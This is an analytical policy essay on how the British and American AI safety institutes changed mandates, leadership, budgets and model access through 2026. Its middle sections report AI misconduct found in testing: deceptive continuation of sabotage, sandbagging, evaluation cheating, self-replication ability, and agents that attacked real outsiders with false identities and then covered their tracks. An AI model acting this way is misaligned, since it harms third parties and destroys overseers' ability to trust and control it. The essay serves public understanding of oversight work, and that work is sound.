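Trump issued America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It contained nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), and several were for CAISI. The center was to lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, working with the models' developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It was also to look for weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' AI, especially where American infrastructure relied on it. Both tasks were already in the June statement.

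The plan also called for CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. This is a test for bias, a subject Kyle had removed from UK AISI's work, but it applies only to a rival country's models. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide companies use to manage the risks of their AI systems.

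The plan also gives more weight to future dangers than Lutnick's statement does. It says the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks in the near future. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and it proposes that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. The plan does not name loss of control as a risk for CAISI to evaluate, but proposing research to improve control implies that control might fail.

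These were recommendations, and the plan itself provided no funding. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, called CAISI a base of expertise but argued that no existing federal institution had the flexibility, scale and technical depth to support the administration's AI agenda. It proposed a new national laboratory sponsored by Commerce.

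### Continuity or a change of priorities

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had shown little concern about the British renaming, welcomed the American one. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed out that CAISI would still evaluate models and examine the risks of both domestic and foreign ones. The group added that NIST's work on frontier AI had begun in Trump's first term and that Trump's budget proposed to maintain funding for AI research. Carson also wanted Congress to give CAISI more resources and authority, so he had a reason to stress what both parties could support.

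Carvao (2025), in an opinion article listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, took the opposite view. He called the new name "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities towards AI development". He argued that the government had moved from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to putting innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

Carson is right about the tests, since the center kept its agreements with developers, its work on weapons and cyberattacks, and its place inside NIST. But Carvao is right that the purpose changed. Lutnick named industry as the center's main partner, made competition with China part of its mandate, and gave it a duty to oppose foreign regulation. None of these follows from a core mission of testing models for danger.

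CAISI's later description of itself is closer to Carvao's. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the center's five focus areas: the adoption of AI across the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, strategic competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. The list does not mention the center's tests of whether American models can help build weapons, which fit under secure deployment at best. Still, a summary slide does not cancel the functions of June 2025, and "above all" is too strong for a government that kept the dangerous-capability tests and asked for research on control. Carvao also makes the old institute sound more ambitious than its written tasks, which were mostly about standards and testing.

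### From AI to "super intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that AI needed a new name, because "artificial" made it sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to use the new term, or "SI", in letters, reports, websites and policy documents.

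Superintelligence usually means machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field, as Jason Blazakis defined it in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). He noted that people who fear human extinction from AI use the word for the systems that worry them. Trump's order uses the term more broadly. Stanciuc explained that it defines SI as whatever American law already defines as AI, which includes simple models as well as frontier ones. Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate.

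CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The table compares the functions listed on NIST's CAISSI web page in autumn 2026 with Lutnick's statement.

| Passage | June 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | AI | SI |
| Partners on voluntary standards | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organizations | "NIST staff" |
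| Partner on international standards | The same laboratory | "NIST staff" |
| Risks to prioritise | "Demonstrable risks", with three examples | Unchanged |
| Rivals' AI and international competition | Assess both | Unchanged |
| Foreign regulation | Guard against it if "burdensome and unnecessary" | Unchanged |
| Military partner | Department of Defense | Unchanged |

Apart from the new term, the only difference in the six functions is that NIST no longer names its Information Technology Laboratory, which runs its own AI program. NIST gave no reason, and the change may reflect only an internal reorganisation. The last row suggests that NIST edited the text lightly. The Trump administration was by then calling the Pentagon the Department of War, as in the White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but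 the old name stayed in CAISSI's functions.

The center's early publications under its new name also continue its earlier work. NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to studies of uplift, which it now calls "SI-driven uplift". Another document advises on preparing for incidents while developers train and evaluate their systems.

The new term could still change the mandate later. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition of super intelligence for Congress and advise it on whether that definition should replace the legal definition of AI. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, closer to the usual meaning of the word, CAISSI's functions might cover fewer systems even though their wording stayed the same. A definition that restated the present one would not change the mandate.

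On the day he signed the order, Trump also announced a pact with the heads of leading technology companies, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits to ensure their models behave as intended. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the pact is voluntary, and the companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. They could therefore meet its terms without involving CAISSI.

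The pact followed several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control. TechSpot had also reported that OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. An event like that nearly meets the definition of loss of control, and demonstrates the risk without relying on a forecast. NIST nevertheless kept the three examples Lutnick had chosen in June 2025, and changed "AI" to "SI" in the sentence before them.

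## What the institutes tested and reported after the change

After its renaming, UK AISI published more about loss of control than about any other risk, and it published no study mainly about bias. The American center published at least four assessments of Chinese models and worked with a company on a new test of chemistry knowledge. The work of both institutes broadly fit their new mandates, but UK AISI also continued its safety work after dropping "safety" from its name.

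### Counting the British publications

UK AISI listed 72 posts on its blog between the renaming in February 2025 and 26 October 2026. The table assigns each post one main subject, based on its title and one-line summary.

| Main subject | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, including alignment and oversight | 18 | Self-replication, sabotage of research, escape from test environments |
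| Cyber | 9 | Tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the gap between open and closed models |
| Societal effects | 8 | Persuasion, election information, productivity at work |
| Safeguards | 6 | New ways to break them, weaknesses of open models |
| Crime | 3 | Fraud, images of child sexual abuse |
| Chemistry and biology | 2 | Data filtering, rebuilding biological AI tools |
| Testing methods and tools | 11 | Statistics, software for reading transcripts |
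| Partnerships, plans and general reviews | 15 | Agreements with Microsoft and Google DeepMind |

Some of these choices are arguable. Four posts in the first row concern models that misbehaved during cyber tests. If they counted as cyber instead, loss of control would still be the most common risk, with 14 posts to cyber's 13.

Of the 25 posts on the same list from before the renaming, at most two are mainly about loss of control. One is a plan for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting), and the other is about automating AI research. The institute published more on most subjects as it grew, but the share of posts on loss of control also rose, from under a tenth to a quarter.

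The count is a poor guide to how staff spent their time, since a partnership notice counts as much as an experiment with thousands of people. The figure for chemistry and biology is also almost certainly too low. The AI Security Institute left its work on dangerous science out of its May 2025 public research agenda because the work is sensitive. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute acknowledged that it had so far shared its results mainly with government and AI companies.

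Seven of the 72 titles and summaries name the models the institute tested. Five of the seven concern models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and two concern Chinese models. None of the 72 mentions bias or discrimination.

### Misuse, safeguards and society

UK AISI published its fullest set of results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems. It does not identify the models or their developers, so readers can see how fast the field is moving but not which company has the weakest safeguards.

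On average, the best models completed 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete a task requiring more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber task that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months, and in May 2026 the institute reported that recent models were improving faster than that.

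UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest cyber test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders planted no way in, and specialists reviewed the security of its design. Both OpenAI models in the title broke through it. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

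In biology, AISI had people without scientific training write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some using a frontier model and others only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher for the group with the model. Workable instructions are still some way from a successful experiment, but AISI also reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

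The institute found a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across many kinds of forbidden request) for every system it tested. But some safeguards had improved greatly. Experts needed 10 minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later.

Such safeguards matter less once anyone can download and modify a similar model. In summer 2026, UK AISI compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, with closed ones on cyber tasks. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays that short, defenders will have less than a year after a skill appears in a closed model before it appears in an open one, whose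 safeguards users can remove.

The institute also continued its social research, including on disinformation, which Kyle had not mentioned when he publicly described its work in February 2025. That autumn it published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters. Its researchers surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, chatbots reduced belief in false information about as much as ordinary internet searches did. Another study found that larger models were more persuasive on political issues, and that techniques for making models more persuasive often made them less accurate.

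The institute also found that a third of the 2,028 people in a representative British survey had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. These studies do not replace bias work such as the 2023 career-advice demonstration, which measured whether a model treated users differently because of their parents' wealth. A voter study measures how a chatbot affects its users' beliefs.

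### Loss of control: abilities and intentions

The AI Security Institute's research agenda gives loss of control more space than any of Kyle's four documents did. Alongside the work on autonomous systems, one team develops ways to restrain models and another works on alignment, which means making a model reliably act as people intend. The institute wrote that there were no known reliable methods for preventing sufficiently capable systems from getting around safeguards and causing harm. Its alignment team wanted AI systems to stay honest even when they become more capable than people.

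It also paid others to work on the problem. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced grants to 60 projects, and contributions from new partners brought the total to £27 million, more than twice the $10 million that Congress provided for US AISI in 2024.

In its own tests, the institute examines separately whether a model could escape control and whether it would try. RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication, covers whether it could. To copy itself across the internet, a model would have to obtain its own weights, acquire computing power, install itself there and stay there undetected. Researchers broke this into smaller tasks, such as passing an identity check at a financial service or buying time on a cloud computer. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, while two models in summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time.

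These tasks are simplified. The models did best at the early stages, which involve obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves and remain in place. AISI concluded that models at that time were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions.

The institute also studied sandbagging, in which a model hides a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. Models could do this when researchers told them to. To find out whether they did it unprompted, the institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor would have missed any sandbagging that didn't show in the models' written reasoning.

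UK AISI also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. AI companies increasingly use models to help with this research, and a model that secretly weakened it could make its successors more dangerous. In November 2025 the institute reported on three Anthropic models that it had placed in simulated laboratories as research assistants. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes an expanded test from the following spring, which had 297 scenarios and covered four Anthropic models, including two that the company had not yet released.

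None of the four models started sabotaging research on its own. The researchers then made the test harder by having another model write the beginning of a realistic sabotage attempt. They then cut it off at various points and presented it to the tested model as its own earlier work. The tested model could correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
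| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning often differed from what it told the user. In 65% of the cases where the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute could not explain the difference.

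The absence of spontaneous sabotage is encouraging but weak evidence, because all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when researchers asked them to, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The results on continuing sabotage are harder to dismiss on those grounds, since behaving better for the testers would have lowered the percentages. But models in real use might seldom be given a half-finished sabotage attempt to continue.

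### The incident of July 2026

The institute's most striking evidence on loss of control came from a routine cyber test. Staff asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and ran the exercise 122 times. They allowed access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic.

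AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents had taken 19 actions outside the exercise, against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside the exercise in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44.

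In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, a supply-chain attack that would have reached everyone who used the software. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

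The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. But it acknowledged that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

The institute accepted part of the blame. It had not reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable, and its staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had all the information they needed.

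A more serious objection is that the agent may have thought everyone it dealt with was part of the simulation. The institute investigated this by recreating the test in a fully simulated environment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

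They therefore advised testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence that a model does not act as intended, even if its reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for practical purposes, because a model that concludes on poor grounds that its victims are not real is dangerous whether or not that conclusion is sincere.

The institute quickly turned the incident into a regular test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the institute checked whether the model would make similar attacks, this time with other language models simulating every website and person it dealt with. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate than for two earlier OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives the rate as 29.2% of simulations. The testers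 had again switched off the filters that block such attacks, so the figure measures how often the model attempts them, not how often they would get through in public use.

The institute observed agents deceiving people without instructions to do so, and measured how often a new model attempted the same thing. The incident and the later test do not show that people are about to lose control of AI. The institute stopped the July test within about an hour of the alert, and no agent tried to break out of the sealed part of the test environment. The institute also investigated the causes and published them, which it probably would not have had the staff or a reason to do if it had abandoned safety work.

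### What the American center tested

CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and again in May 2026. In summer 2026 it assessed two more Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, jointly with UK AISI, Kimi K3. This focus followed from the center's new instructions, since Lutnick had told it to compare American and rival systems and Trump had called for research on Chinese models in his Action Plan.

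UK AISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. There is little reason to doubt this result, even though it suited a US administration that wanted American dominance in AI. UK AISI shared responsibility for the test, and it also found a lag of several months when it separately compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models.

In November and December 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office, US AISI and UK AISI published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's four later assessments name Chinese models in their titles. CAISI may have tested many American models under its agreements with developers, but the public could learn much more from its assessments about the weaknesses of Chinese models.

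According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the center also examined how AI agents cheat in evaluations on its research blog. An agent cheats when it gets a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend, for example by finding the answer instead of solving the problem. A tester who misses the cheating will overestimate the agent's ability, which is a problem for every subject in the mandate. Cheating is also relevant to loss of control, because the agent is pursuing a goal by means people did not want it to use. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

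DualChem, the American body's most detailed test of a weapons-related risk, appeared in October 2026, after the body had become CAISSI. It contains 600 chemistry questions, such as how to carry out a synthesis, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI developed it in partnership with the center. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested roughly 30 frontier models on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

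The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Their assessments of which questions were dangerous differed considerably from the experts'. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

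Scale's research lead said the aim was to measure how much a model could help a novice. DualChem does not measure this directly because it tests models, not people. A correct answer about a synthesis helps only someone who can carry it out, so UK AISI also runs studies with human participants. DualChem can still show which models answer risky questions accurately, and keeping the questions private makes it harder for developers to train models to pass.

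The project also continued through both American renamings. US AISI had agreed to the partnership with Scale in February 2025, before Lutnick changed the institute's name and mandate. Trump's officials let the project finish, which is evidence against the claim that they simply closed down testing for dangerous capabilities. But chemical weapons were among Lutnick's three examples of demonstrable risks, so the project is good evidence only that testing continued within his priorities.

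None of these American publications is mainly a test of whether a model could escape human control. The work on cheating comes closest, but it includes no equivalent of the British series on self-replication, sabotage and deception.

### Steering research without censorship

Officials can keep a risk out of an institute's findings by stopping the work needed to test for it. Someone has to decide that the risk is worth measuring, assign staff, design a test and obtain the models. If officials stop this process at the start, there is no draft for a minister to block and no result for a researcher to leak. The institute can then truthfully report that it found no evidence of the risk, and outsiders may take this to mean that the risk is small.

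Bias is the clearest British example. The natural next step after the 2023 career-advice demonstration was a robust evaluation, but the institute has published none since Kyle removed bias from its priorities. Its work therefore doesn't show whether newer models treat poorer teenagers more fairly, and Kyle did not have to censor any results to create this gap.

In the United States, the choice of models had a similar effect. Lutnick told CAISI to look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. If the center looks mainly at Chinese models, it will find such behaviour mainly there, even if American models have the same fault. The published results may each be accurate and still, together, mislead readers about where the danger lies.

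Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that DualChem covers chemistry because officials chose it when the company asked which area of national security to begin with. He added that Scale could easily build similar tests "across any domains that they care about". If he is right, an American test for loss of control depends mainly on officials asking for one, although it would be harder to design than a set of chemistry questions.

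Every research body has to set priorities because it has more possible subjects than staff, and elected ministers have a legitimate say in how it spends public money. The AI Security Institute published sensible criteria for choosing its subjects: the severity of the harm, the threat to national security, whether advanced AI makes the danger worse, and whether a government body is best placed to work on it. Bias in career advice could score poorly on the first two criteria without any political pressure. However, in its plans for several subjects, the institute said that future topics would be "informed by government priorities", so an outsider cannot tell which omissions are scientific judgements and which reflect ministers' wishes.

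The British record also shows the limits of this kind of control. The July 2026 exercise was not designed to study loss of control, and an institute with a purely cyber mandate could have run it and found the same attack. But UK AISI already had alignment researchers, who recreated the test and worked out what was wrong with the model's reasoning. Without them, the institute might have recorded the episode as a failure of its own security, tightened its network and learned little about the models.

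Ministers had not planned for that discovery, but they had kept the teams that could interpret it. They would have to approve any substantial new role for the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective and propose that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers. They acknowledge that this would take it beyond security research and require "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate".

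## Leaders, money and access to models

A government can redirect an institute without rewriting its mandate by choosing who runs it, setting its budget and influencing whether companies give it access to their models. The American center lost two directors and a director-designate in eighteen months, and it still gets $10 million a year, the same as in 2024. UK AISI has had steadier leaders and about eight times as much money. But in September 2026 it lost early access to some new American models, after the White House asked companies to hold them back.

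### The American directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump's inauguration. She had come from Biden's White House, so her departure probably surprised few people. Later that month journalists reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees, who are recent hires with weaker job protection. NIST dismissed about 70 people in early March. The institute was only a year old, so most of its 30 or so staff were probably recent hires. A general cut would therefore have affected it more than older parts of NIST, and could have removed its testers even if no official had decided against testing.

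In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

There are two accounts of why Fall replaced Burns. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a vaguer explanation, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. By the department's account, Burns had not finished joining when it selected Fall.

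These accounts are compatible, because the department never explained why it wanted a different direction. The Post's explanation is plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Burns's most recent job was at Anthropic, so the Commerce Department presumably knew about it when it picked him. An objection that surfaced only afterwards more likely came from outside the department, as the Post reported.

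Burns's recent employment at Anthropic was a reasonable concern, because the director of CAISI oversees tests of Anthropic's and its competitors' models and might favour one side. But the department could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, and it did not cite a conflict of interest when it dropped him. Excluding people who recently worked at AI companies would also leave few candidates with experience of testing frontier models. UK AISI recruited one of its research directors from Google DeepMind. If the Post is right, the White House rejected a technically qualified candidate because of a quarrel with his former employer, which may deter later candidates.

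Fall held the post for about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July 2026, and an official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". The department had not suggested this in April, when its spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would bring the leadership needed to ensure that America "leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models".

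Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the center still had none sixteen weeks later.

The center kept working during the vacancy. In October, for example, Scale AI published the DualChem chemistry test with it. But Raman also has to run and protect the rest of NIST, and the center has nobody whose only job is to argue for its budget, negotiate with companies or resist a request from the White House.

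### An informal line to the White House

Such requests may have become more likely. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the article does not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

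Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy instead. Others told the news agency that working closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

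Biden's 2024 memorandum already required the institute to send its safety findings to the White House, but that requirement was public. An informal arrangement leaves no public record of what the White House asked for, and officials can use it to influence which tests the center runs as well as to receive the results.

Neither side has much evidence so far. The news agency did not report that the White House had changed any of the center's findings, and the center has not received the extra money that closeness to the White House might bring. The main evidence of a problem is that the center had also stopped publishing its assessments, but nobody has shown that the White House ordered this.

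### The British leaders and a new prime minister

UK AISI changed its leaders more gradually. Oliver Ilott directed it in 2024, and it now has two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung was chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, when she became vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances and does not suggest a dispute. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

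According to the announcement, Leung had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, thanked her for building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres. She was therefore helping the government to expand the industry while in charge of the institute's technical work. Her two roles gave the institute access to Downing Street, but they also meant that she had a stake in policies that an alarming test result could have disrupted.

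The larger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and reorganised the government's departments within days. He merged the technology department, DSIT, with the Department for Business and Trade and returned digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, 2026, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*). Ball wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) that Burnham had scattered technology policy across government. In September, ministers admitted that parts of DSIT had still not been assigned to a new department (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

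Official pages differ on which department the institute belonged to after this. The government's page places it in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the others. But the institute's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT in October, as did the footer of the page where the institute published a letter to Burnham on 30 November.

The institute's website is almost certainly out of date, because DSIT no longer exists. The Cabinet Office announced Leung's appointment and answered journalists' questions about the institute in September. The prime minister's office published the November letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) on a page that gives a Cabinet Office email address for requesting other formats.

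One clear advantage of the move to the Cabinet Office is that the institute does not work for the ministers responsible for promoting business, who run DSIT's successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The American center is still part of a department that promotes business, the Commerce Department. However, the Cabinet Office is closer to the prime minister, and Burnham moved the institute there as easily as Kyle had changed its priorities.

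The institute's closeness to government has helped it get a hearing. On 29 November its directors warned Burnham about the growing risks of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day he quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee: "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors had added that they remained highly uncertain, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

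This supports the American argument that a tester near the head of government gains influence. But Burnham already planned to make AI a priority of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, so the warning suited him. Being close to the prime minister might not have the same effect under one who wanted reassurance.

### Ten million dollars

According to ABC News, the American center's budget was $10 million a year in late 2026, the same as in 2024 and about one-eighth of the British institute's. That would put the British budget at around $80 million a year.

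Over the same period Lutnick gave the center new tasks. In May 2026 it reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms, so it now works with five large developers instead of two.

If one specialist costs about $250,000 a year, including salary and overheads, a $10 million budget pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing, laboratory studies or outside contractors. A center of that size must choose between subjects, and its staff would tend to start with the ones its mandate names. A small budget therefore strengthens the priorities the commerce secretary has set. Tests for loss of control, which the American mandate does not require, would be easy to postpone.

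OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company may want a competent tester and may also prefer one federal office to many separate regulators. Whatever the motive, it is awkward for the center to need a company it tests to argue for its budget.

British ministers have been more generous, but their funding also depends on political decisions. DSIT's 2023 promise of steady funding was conditional. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the November Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This came on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The office did not say how much of either sum would go to the institute, and protecting every school and hospital could easily use up most of the money.

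The British institute's larger budget gives it some protection from pressure. It can run a large alignment programme alongside its cyber tests, so ministers can add a subject without forcing it to drop another. It can also compete for staff, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it pays less than private companies. But companies can still decline to share their models with it, however much money or staff it has.

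### When companies hold models back

UK AISI cannot compel companies to share their models, but companies have had good reasons to cooperate. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and developers would rather fix them before customers or criminals discover them. In July 2026 Anthropic let the institute test Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

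Less than two months later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access to it. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time the company had released a model without British testing. The omission was serious because Anthropic had designed the model for cybersecurity and life sciences, two areas the institute considers especially dangerous. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the model had relaxed safeguards and that only approved partners could use it.

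Anthropic said that only American organisations could have the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Asked about the omission, the Cabinet Office said that the UK institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The UK government had no legal right to demand the model. It had a relationship with Anthropic to preserve and did not complain about being left out.

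The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. Stan (2026) wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official had confirmed the report. By then the companies had released three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described these releases as a second blow to the institute that month.

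Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House's stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. This concern has some basis, since a model that is good at breaking into computers could expose weaknesses that the government would want to repair first. A senior official also told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

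Although the request formally changed only the order of testing, a company that finishes its American tests a few days before a launch has no time left for British ones. The institute can then examine the model only after customers have it, when its advice can no longer prevent a bad release. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which shows that both governments can complete their tests when the company allows enough time.

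The evidence suggests that Anthropic made its decision because of the White House's request. The White House made the same request to OpenAI, and Anthropic kept working with the institute on the incident in which Mythos 5 agents attacked outsiders during a test. In October, Anthropic and the institute published their investigations of Mythos 5 at the same time. Another possible explanation is the institute's report on the incident, published on 4 August. Anthropic might have hesitated to give its next model to a tester that had just embarrassed it and whose own network had let the agents out.

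Anthropic also had strong reasons to accept a request from the White House. In June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, cutting off foreign users, because it worried that the models could help attackers. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic said then that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though it called their participation voluntary.

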